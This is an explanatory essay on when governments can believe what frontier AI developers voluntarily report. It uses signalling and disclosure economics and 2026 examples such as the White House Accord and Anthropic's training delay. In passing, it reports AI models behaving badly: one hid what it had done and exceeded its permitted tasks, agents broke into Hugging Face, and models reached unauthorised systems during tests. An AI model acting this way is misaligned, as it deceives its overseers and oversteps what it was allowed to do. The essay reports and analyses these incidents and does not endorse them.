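# When governments can believe what AI developers voluntarily tell them

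## What do AI developers tell governments voluntarily, and why might a government doubt it?

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), voluntary disclosure is information that a developer gives a government without being legally required to. The developer may publish the information or share it in confidence. Most of it comes from frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. It tends to cover things officials cannot observe from outside, such as how much computing power a company uses or what an unreleased model can do. Officials use these reports to plan defences and draft laws, and the companies that write them have a stake in what the officials decide.

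A recent example concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank logins and private messages. On 2 December 2026, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", a judgement they reached with the companies involved, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries, as Paoletto noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026).

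An official who receives a report like this has to ask whether it is true and whether it leaves anything out. Nuclear inspectors call these the correctness and completeness of a declaration. Correctness is easier to check here. A few days earlier, Anthropic, a frontier developer, had published research on possible attacks against lattice cryptography, a family of methods behind some of the newer encryption standards. It had first shown the results to the government and to outside cryptographers, who can check a mathematical argument line by line. (It is unclear whether the agencies had this research in mind; the NSA referred to companies in the plural.) But cryptographers can't tell the official what else a company's model found that the company didn't disclose. If a company is withholding a more serious finding, the judgement that the threat is not immediate may be wrong, even if everything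 the companies disclosed is accurate.

### Where the voluntary part begins and ends

Some reports to governments are compulsory. Federal measures in the United States are still voluntary, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to the lawyer Tam's *United States*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Frontier developers will then have 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, to report a critical safety incident, and the larger ones will also have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that has to report an incident to one of these states might also tell the British government about it without being required to. Officials who can compare the two reports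 may learn something about the voluntary one.

Developers also publish a lot for their customers. A major model usually comes with a system card, the developer's description of the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Buyers, rivals and officials read it. It counts as voluntary disclosure if the developer publishes it to inform a government, for instance because it promised that government it would. Because the card is public, a company will leave out things it might tell an official in confidence, such as the size of its next training run.

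### What compute is

Many of these reports are about compute, the computing work that goes into training, testing or running AI models. In training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the many billions of numbers inside it, until the model does well on a vast body of examples. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to do a task for the developer's own researchers. The usual unit for training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Lawmakers have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold above which a model deserves special attention.

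A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a round figure for illustration, would need about 69 million hours, or nearly 8,000 years, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Thirty thousand such chips would finish in a little over three months. A developer can state the same work in operations, chip-hours or money, but these measures don't change in proportion, because chips sit idle, runs fail and rental prices change. The count of operations also depends on which training is included. New York's threshold counts the original run and the later rounds of training that shape a model's behaviour (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). A developer free to choose what to count could report only the original run without saying anything false.

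### Five kinds of report

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an early and fairly full list of what developers might report. Three of its ten authors were at Google DeepMind or worked on the paper there, so the list partly reflects a developer's view of what is feasible. Kolt and colleagues argue for reporting because companies hold information that governments lack. They say that developments in AI have often caught regulators off guard, and that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other systems are built. Their list ranges from upcoming training runs to "near misses", harms that almost happened. To judge whether a government can believe such reports, it is more useful to sort them by what a developer could gain from slanting them, which gives five kinds.

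Reports of compute use help a government judge how soon a more capable model may arrive and who is building it. But a developer can gain by understating or overstating the figure. A low figure keeps the company under a threshold and hides its actual compute use from rivals, while a high one impresses investors. Officials will also want to know how the total is divided between training, experiments and serving customers, but a company can reclassify work without changing the total.

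Safety spending is the money, staff or compute that a developer says it devotes to making its models safe. Officials want to use it to judge whether precautions are keeping up with capabilities. Developers are tempted only to overstate this spending, and they can do so without lying because each decides for itself what counts as safety. For example, a developer could count training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, which may make the model safer and certainly makes it easier to sell. The list from Kolt and colleagues does not include safety spending.

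Test results bear most directly on how dangerous a model is. Developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them. A low score on dangerous abilities makes a release easier to defend, and a company can get one without falsifying anything. It can give the model few attempts or poor tools, or leave in place the refusals that a determined attacker would remove. However, a company that sells to network defenders has a reason to advertise a high score on hacking.

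A report on security practices describes who can access a model's weights and what would stop a thief from copying them. Governments care about this because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers benefit from appearing well defended, so they may write vaguely to hide weaknesses. They also have an honest reason to be vague, because details about the defences would help an attacker. An official reading a vague report cannot tell why it is vague.

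Incidents are the fifth kind of information. Officials want to hear about all of them, including near misses, so that they can warn others and see patterns across companies. A developer that keeps quiet avoids embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, but some have come forward. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, as Mascellino recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A company has little reason to invent such an incident, but it may leave others out or understate how serious the reported ones were.

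Many developers have staff who want governments to understand the risks, and Kolt and colleagues argue that sharing reports of failures would help developers manage risk, so it would be wrong to conclude that developers mostly lie. But an official can't tell a careful company from a careless one by the text alone, because both can submit the same text.

### The channels

In July 2023 several leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. These included "reporting their AI systems' capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use" and letting third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them. The developers did not agree on common measures, so two companies could both follow the wording and still produce reports that nobody could compare. Some developers promised the British government "early or priority access to models for research and safety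 purposes". Britain also asked several companies to describe their safety practices, and published the answers.

Sixteen companies signed the next set of voluntary commitments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came near them, and to be open about how it applied the framework. The companies could withhold details from the public if releasing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They still agreed to share more of those details in confidence with trusted parties, including their home governments.

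Testing agreements give a government more than the company's word, because the developer hands over the model. The model goes to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain and to CAISSI in the United States, a Commerce Department centre called CAISI until 2026 and the US AI Safety Institute before that. When the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said that it had completed more than forty evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Cumhuriyet's *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*. Switching off a model's refusals lets an examiner learn what it can do, rather than mainly how often the public version declines. The agreements are voluntary, though, so a developer can still decide which model to offer and when.

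In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added another layer of testing, under which the government asks companies for access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the details by the start of August. The tests measure hacking ability, but a White House official did not immediately explain the metrics or how results would be reported, as Rozen wrote in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). In September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither the administration nor the companies had to release results or even say who had taken part. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders could learn little from that. *The White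 House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, accepts that some details need secrecy but sees no reason to hide the criteria or which models the framework covers. That seems right, since readers cannot interpret a pass without knowing what the test required.

The most prominent channel is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump directed federal agencies to use for AI on the same day.) Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text fills one page and describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

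1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
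3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the internal team and the external auditor and makes sure that repairs follow.

The National Law Review points out that the Accord contains no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. The Accord does not name the auditors or define what would make one independent, and it does not require anyone to publish their findings. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and one sentence near the end reads: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The auditors report to the company's own board, and nobody is required to pass their findings to the government, so officials will learn from the audits only what the companies volunteer.

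The signatories have since added deadlines. Members of the administration's AI task force met them on 3 December 2026, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the terms from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By the same day, each company "will aim to have" a board committee meet to review its compliance, a weaker commitment than the others. The controls are to monitor "critical areas", which the parties have not yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on reporting by the news site Semafor. The schedule does not specify what the auditors will examine or who will read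 their findings.

Congress may yet make some of these disclosures compulsory. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and proposals to require incident reports are circulating, as Lau, Frame and colleagues describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is a partial precedent. It required developers to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the weights and the results of safety tests for any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data). Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and since then the federal government has had to ask developers to share this information voluntarily.

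### Promises and reports

Much of what companies tell governments through these channels is promises about the future, though the cryptography disclosure of December 2026 was a report about the past. Officials have different reasons to doubt each kind of statement. A report is already true or false when an official reads it, and records, chips or witnesses could settle which if the official could reach them. A promise can't be checked that way yet, so the official can only ask whether the company is sincere and will still want to keep the promise when a rival is about to release a stronger model. Some statements fall between the two. "We are investing heavily in safety", for example, sounds like a report but, like a promise with no date, commits the company to little.

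Once the Accord's deadlines pass, signatories will be able to report whether they have kept some of their promises. Until 31 December, a signatory can say only that it intends to hire an external auditor. From 1 January, it can say whether it has one, and an official can ask for the auditor's name and the contract.

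## When does the cost of a statement make it believable?

Until 31 December, a signatory's statement that it intends to hire an auditor is close to cheap talk, which is economists' term for a statement that costs nothing to make, that nobody can check and that brings no penalty if it is false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey something when the speaker and the listener want partly the same outcome, although it gets vaguer as their interests diverge. An official who ignores all such statements may therefore lose information.

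Their best-known example adapts easily to AI. Suppose that a model's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and that only the developer knows it. The government sets precautions on the same scale and wants them to equal the danger. The developer agrees that more dangerous models need more precautions, but always wants them 10 points lighter. If officials took exact numbers at face value, the developer of a 50-point model would report 40. Officials would learn to add 10, the developer would start reporting 30, and before long the numbers would be meaningless.

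Two vague messages can still be believable if "low" means a danger below 70 and "high" means one above it. Officials who hear "low" set precautions at 35, the middle of that range, and officials who hear "high" set them at 85. The developer of a 50-point model wants precautions of 40, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it truthfully says "low". The developer of an 80-point model wants 70, so it truthfully says "high". The cutoff has to be 70 because the developer of a 70-point model wants precautions of 60, midway between 35 and 85. If the precautions the two sides wanted were only 5 points apart instead of 10, three messages could be believable. If they were 25 or more points apart, officials could learn nothing from what the developer tells them.

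In this example, a warning is more informative than a reassurance. "High" narrows the danger to a range of 30 points and "low" only to a range of 70, because the developer leans towards "low" and says it more often. By the same reasoning, officials could learn more from the companies' news that some cryptographic systems had weaknesses than from their agreement that the threat was not immediate.

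The example depends on officials knowing the direction and size of the developer's bias. They often don't know this about AI developers, since a company that sells to network defenders may be biased in the opposite direction.

### Signals that only a careful developer would pay for

A developer that wants officials to believe more than cheap talk can convey may try to back its claims by spending money. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when this works. Employers can't see how able applicants are, and every applicant claims to be able. A degree can identify the able ones even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get one. The others don't get one because it would cost them more than the higher wage is worth.

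Suppose two developers, one careful and one careless, both claim to be careful. Being believed is worth 60 units to each. They can back the claim by moving some of their compute from new products to safety work. Each percentage point of compute moved costs the careful developer 4 units and the careless one 12. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates what an official should look for.

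| Share of compute moved | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain | Who moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48 | 24 | Both |
| 5% | 40 | 0 | Only the careful one |
| 10% | 20 | −60 | Only the careful one |
| 15% | 0 | −120 | Only the careful one |
| 20% | −20 | −180 | Neither |

Any share from 5 to 15 percent produces separation, meaning that careful and careless developers choose different signals. The careless developer breaks even at 5 percent and the careful one at 15 percent. The table assumes that, when breaking even, the careless developer doesn't meet the demand and the careful one does. A demand for 3 percent is too weak, because the careless developer would pay 36 to gain 60. At 20 percent, the careful developer refuses too.

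If each percentage point cost both developers 12, no required share would let an official tell them apart. Both would move any share below 5 percent and refuse to move any share above it. At exactly 5 percent both would break even, so an official would learn nothing from their choice. Raising the demand from 5 to 50 percent would make the cost ten times larger without helping the official distinguish them. When a company announces a large sacrifice, the size of the sacrifice matters much less than whether a careless company would have found it harder to make.

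There are reasons to expect that it would. A careful developer already employs safety researchers who can use extra chips, and it values their findings. It may also find recruiting easier. In a passage quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that many people joined the company because of some responsible practice it was known for. A careless company without that reputation would benefit less. But thezvi worries that candidates may praise the practice because they think it will help them get the job, in which case a careless company could attract them with a good imitation of it.

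There are also reasons to expect the cost to be the same for careful and careless companies. A chip-hour has the same market price whoever gives it up, and Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Where costs do differ, the cause may be wealth. A careless company with chips to spare could move 10 percent of them to safety research more easily than a careful start-up could, so an official who rewarded the move would favor the richer company.

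Being believed may also be worth more to a careless developer, because it has more to hide and so more to gain from escaping scrutiny. If being believed were worth 240 to the careless developer and still 60 to the careful one, the careless one would match any share up to 20 percent, while the careful one would go no higher than 15. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a severe version of this problem between states, in asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state might expect to gain so much from such AI that it would make large sacrifices now, wait until it had the power, and then drop the pretence. Companies have less to gain, but a developer that expects its next model to be worth far more than its current one has a similar reason to behave well for a while.

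### Making lies expensive instead

The careful developer in the example was telling the truth from the start and still had to spend at least 20 before anyone believed it. A government can avoid this waste by leaving honest reports cheap and making lies expensive. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave economists the standard way to think about this, in which a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected penalty. Applied to reports, the threat deters a lie when

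probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the lie.

If a lie gains a developer 60 and the detection rate is 10 percent, the penalty must be at least 600, assuming the liar keeps the gain after officials expose the lie. If exposure wipes out the gain, 540 is enough. Raising the detection rate to 30 percent lowers the 600 to 200. When the penalty works, nobody lies, so nobody incurs it, and honest developers lose almost nothing.

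Its weak point is that officials have to estimate the chance of detecting a lie, but they see only the lies they catch. An official who assumes 30 percent when the true chance is 10 percent will set the penalty at a third of what it should be. Officials can't guard against this by choosing an enormous penalty, because honest developers make mistakes that investigators could take for lies. If investigators wrongly condemned 2 percent of honest reports, an honest developer facing a penalty of 600 would lose an average of 12 per report. Where reporting is voluntary, the developer can avoid that loss by reporting nothing.

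In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests raising the odds of detection by paying whistleblowers who expose false claims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. One of his examples is a company that deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors. Few outsiders could spot that, but many employees might know. He warns that such payments could also tempt people to leak secrets or to create the misconduct they then report.

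Brundage also points out that a developer may find a true report easy to write but costly to prove, because the evidence can expose trade secrets, private data or security arrangements. Honest reports therefore have a low cost only where somebody can examine the evidence without disclosing it to others. The inequality covers only false statements, so it does not deter a developer from leaving its later rounds of training out of the count.

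### Four ways to attach a cost

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought these ideas to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions that will carry a cost for the sender if it backs down, and they describe four mechanisms. Patell and Guest, who use the same four, trace the list to a 2021 paper by Quek. The list sorts signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct can change that cost.

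**Tying hands** means making a promise in front of an audience that will punish the sender for breaking it. A sender that keeps its word loses nothing. The signatories of the White House Accord tied their hands slightly when they accepted a deadline for hiring auditors, since outsiders will notice if a company misses it. By contrast, OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the AI companies, notes that OpenAI gave no threshold or timeline. Without either, it's hard to see what would count as breaking that promise.

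Tying hands relies on the same deterrence inequality, with lost reputation as the penalty, so it needs an audience that cares whether the promise is kept. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. Shareholders might be just as forgiving towards a company that released a profitable model ahead of its safety schedule. Patell and Guest add that a sender can change after sending its signal, because new people take over or the same people change their goals. A promise made by a company's founders may mean less once the company has public shareholders.

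**Sunk costs** are costs that the sender pays at the start and cannot recover. CSET gives the example of large investments in AI testing facilities. A developer's report that it has built such a facility is stronger evidence than a plan to build one, because the money has already been spent. In a comparable disclosure about security, Anthropic said that it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The clusters were presumably expensive, but they also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, so a company that cared only about profit might have built them too.

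**Installment costs** come after a statement is made, and they recur. The examples in the brief include continued verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres. A developer that sent a government a checkable account of its chip use every quarter would use staff time and give up some privacy each time. This suits a government that worries about a company changing. If the company turned careless and no longer wanted anyone looking, it would have to keep sending the accounts or stop, and officials would notice if it stopped.

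**Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back through what it does afterwards. CSET gives the example of investing in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can follow more easily. Suppose a developer pays more to build such a model, reports its test results and lets examiners trace how the model reached its answers. The developer will recover some of that money if it uses what it can now see to find faults early, but not if it never looks. Reducible costs come closest to Spence's condition, because careful behaviour makes the signal cheaper.

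The brief's definition doesn't fit all four equally well. A sender bears sunk costs whether or not it later backs down, so they show only that it could bear them and thought doing so worthwhile. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, commercial actors may also think about costs differently from governments, and some signals are unintentional. For example, an official may see a product delay as restraint when the engineers see it as ordinary quality control.

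### Models that companies held back

Keeping a finished model off the market looks like one of the most expensive gestures an AI company can make. To judge this gesture as a signal, an official needs to know what the company gave up, who could confirm it, and whether a company interested only in profit would have done the same.

**The first Claude.** In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He chose to continue internal testing instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT some three months later and set off a rush of investment. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, and many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that the company would put safety before money. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner read it in a similar way. They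 classed the delay as an installment cost, since Anthropic went on forgoing revenue for as long as it held the model back. (Toner sat on the board of OpenAI at the time, so she had no obvious reason to flatter its rival.)

The estimate of billions relies partly on hindsight. A signal shows what the sender was willing to lose, which depends on what it expected when it decided. Amodei knew that a release could bring the company "fame and fortune", in TIME's words, but hardly anyone in the summer of 2022 foresaw how large the market for chatbots would be. A small company might also have waited for commercial reasons, for example because an erratic chatbot could have damaged its reputation early on. Outsiders could see that Anthropic released nothing, but they mostly had to rely on the company's own explanation of why. Amodei told TIME that he suspected the decision was right but that it was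 "not totally clear-cut". The episode is decent evidence that the people running Anthropic in 2022 would pass up an opportunity for the sake of caution. It is weaker evidence of how much they would pass up, and little evidence of how the company would act now that it is many times larger.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. OpenAI gave up an upgrade to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex the day before its annual developer conference. But GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so OpenAI gave up only the extra income the new model would have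 earned.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of those test results. The closest thing to one is UK AISI's finding that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, as reported in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That finding makes OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra plausible but doesn't confirm it.

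A profit-seeking company could easily have made the same choice. Customers who hand long tasks to a model don't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport the result, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off that sounds much like product design. The new model gave up less often on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. So the shelving is weak evidence of how careful OpenAI is. OpenAI's description of the model is more believable, because a company gains little by falsely claiming that its own product deceives people.

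**Anthropic's six-week delay.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the original training run) from November to January. The company would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company made it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports, and it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors.

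Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rivals were not waiting, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also paused some general releases, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had announced two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. The company gave up some of its competitive position in early 2027, or whenever the next model would have appeared, but kept most of what it was selling in 2026.

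The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, but this doesn't show that the delay cost nothing. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, funds that track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the newly listed shares that same day.

Tech Trenches makes a strong objection about confirmation. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The 14-day wait has the same problem, because safety work is exempt and the company decides what counts as safety work.

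Better evidence comes from Anthropic's 26 October filing for its stock-market listing, which had already disclosed a delay to investors as a business risk. The company said it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights and intellectual property, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported from Reuters. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay, which seems likely. Even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Under the deterrence inequality, that risk makes the statement believable, which the size of the sacrifice couldn't do.

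However, the filing supports only part of this account. It gives theft as the reason for the delay, and any company with valuable secrets would want to prevent theft. The weeks spent on alignment would be stronger evidence of care, but an official's main source for those is Amodei's essay. Amodei heads a listed company, so the essay also carries some legal risk, though it would be very hard to prove that a company had not tried to improve alignment.

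The filing also gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic would slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi concluded from it that Anthropic would not pace itself unless the whole industry did, and that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has reason to sound commercial to investors and restrained to officials, so an official should give more weight to a claim that its audience does not want to hear. The claim about the delay is somewhat more credible because it first appeared in a document meant to sell shares.

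### The charge that caution is a moat

Some critics accept that these gestures cost money but don't see them as evidence of care. They argue that leading companies pay to appear cautious in order to get laws that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, made this accusation within hours of Amodei's essay. Freedom Bunker reports his view that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. Amodei's proposals include government testing, evaluators inside each company and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just completed an $81 billion share sale can afford these measures, while a newcomer trying to reach the frontier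 would face the same costs with far less money.

The earlier example shows how a moat would affect a signal. Suppose that moving compute to safety also helps to bring about a law worth 120 to any established company, careful or not. The prize rises from 60 to 180. A careless developer will now match any share below 15 percent, so only shares from 15 to 45 percent distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. An official who doesn't know about the extra 120, and still treats 10 percent as proof of care, will believe the careless developer. The signal can still work, but it now requires a larger share of compute, and the official may not know how much larger.

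Amodei answers some of this in his essay. He writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. In passages that thezvi quotes, he wants federal law to be a floor that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to ask that states be free to pass tougher laws or that it remain exposed to lawsuits. The proposed law would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would not bear its costs, though this would not help a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

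Anthropic's lobbying fits the reply less well. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the Politico report, one of Anthropic's policy staff said that the company would revise that part. The later essay may reflect a real change of mind or a response to bad publicity. Officials can find out which by checking whether the next draft sets a minimum standard.

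Even if Anthropic wanted favourable laws, its delay would still be real. That motive matters more for how officials should interpret the company's warnings. In the example of cheap talk, a warning was informative because the developer wanted lighter precautions. But a company may want heavier ones if it expects strict rules to hurt its rivals more than itself. A warning then serves its interests, and a reassurance is more surprising.

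## What can a government conclude when a developer stays silent?

A penalty for false statements does not apply to a developer that leaves something out. Officials may still learn from the omission, because a developer that can prove good news usually has a reason to show it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) make this argument about sellers and buyers, and Milgrom mentions regulated firms and their regulators as another case. The seller in his paper can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, so anything it discloses is a verifiable claim, one that comes with evidence an outsider can test.

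Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and safer models score higher. Each developer can prove its score or say nothing, and each wants officials to think its model is as safe as possible. If officials assume that a silent developer has the average score of 50, every developer above 50 does better by disclosing. Those still silent then average 25. Once officials notice this, developers between 25 and 50 do better by disclosing too, and the average among the silent drops to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer has disclosed except perhaps one with a score of 0, which loses nothing by staying silent.

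The same reasoning applies to vague reports as to silence. In Milgrom's example, a seller says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and a buyer might infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. An official could read "below our danger threshold" as "just below it", since a developer with a wide margin would probably have given the number.

As Milgrom states, the argument assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". This is a strong assumption, and officials can rarely verify such a statement from an AI company.

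### When there may be nothing to disclose

A developer may be silent because it never ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers can withhold news that contains no trade secrets because investors can't be sure they have any news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea. A manager with nothing to report can't prove it, so investors can't distinguish that manager from one who is withholding bad news.

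Take 200 developers, of whom 100 have a safety score and 100 do not. Call the lowest score that anyone discloses T.

1. The 100 developers without a score are silent. Their models would average 50, because in this example safe and unsafe models are equally likely to go untested.
2. Of the 100 developers with a score, T have one below T, because the scores are spread evenly. They are silent too, and they average T/2.
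3. The average for all the silent developers is therefore (100 × 50 + T × T/2) ÷ (100 + T).
4. This average must equal T. If it were lower, developers just below T would gain by disclosing, and if it were higher, developers just above T would gain by staying silent.

Setting the average equal to T gives T² + 200T = 10,000, so T is about 41. The same steps work for other proportions.

| Chance that a developer has a score | Scores it withholds | Share of silent developers that are withholding a score |
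|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 9 | 90% |

The threshold is also the best estimate of a silent developer's score. When half of developers have evidence, an official who assumed that every silent developer was withholding it would be wrong about 71 percent of them. When 99 percent have evidence, the official would usually be right to suspect withholding, but developers with the worst 9 percent of scores would still be able to hide them. An official therefore has to estimate how likely a developer is to have evidence before interpreting its silence.

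Later events sometimes reveal whether a silent developer had evidence. Suppose that half of developers have evidence and that officials estimate a silent developer's score at 41. A developer with a score of 35 therefore stays silent. An outside researcher then finds a flaw in its model, and officials lower their estimate to 30. Now the developer gains by publishing its 35. Jung and Kwon observe that when a company responds to outside bad news with evidence that things are less bad than feared, it shows that it had been withholding information. But a developer might have run the test only after the flaw came out, so officials should ask for the date of the test.

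### When disclosure gives something away

Other developers certainly have evidence but would lose by showing it. Dye's later paper, *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, calls information proprietary if disclosing it reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. Robert Verrecchia had modelled this in 1983 by adding a fixed cost to disclosure. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a simple version that fits the safety scores.

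If publishing a score hurts the developer as much as losing 10 points, a developer whose score is at the threshold T gets T − 10 from disclosing and T/2 from silence. These are equal when T is 20, so that is the threshold. A loss of 30 points raises the threshold to 60, and at 50 points or more nobody discloses. A developer with an above-average score of 55 may therefore stay silent for purely commercial reasons. That cannot happen in Dye's model, where the threshold is always below the average.

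A developer should lose less by telling a government in confidence than by publishing, because rivals don't see the evidence. If it would lose 30 points by publishing and 5 by reporting confidentially, it would stay publicly silent with any score below 60, but refuse to tell officials privately only with a score below 10. An official should therefore be much more suspicious of a private refusal than of public silence. A developer that expects leaks would expect to lose more by reporting confidentially. The loss may also shrink with time, as Zhu notes in slides on *Verrecchia (1983)*, so a developer that refuses before a product launch may be willing to answer afterwards.

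### When officials only say yes or no

Unravelling can also fail because of how officials use a report. In the original argument, the developer gains from any increase in trust. Titova and Zhang (2025) show in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that full disclosure can fail when the receiver has only a few possible responses.

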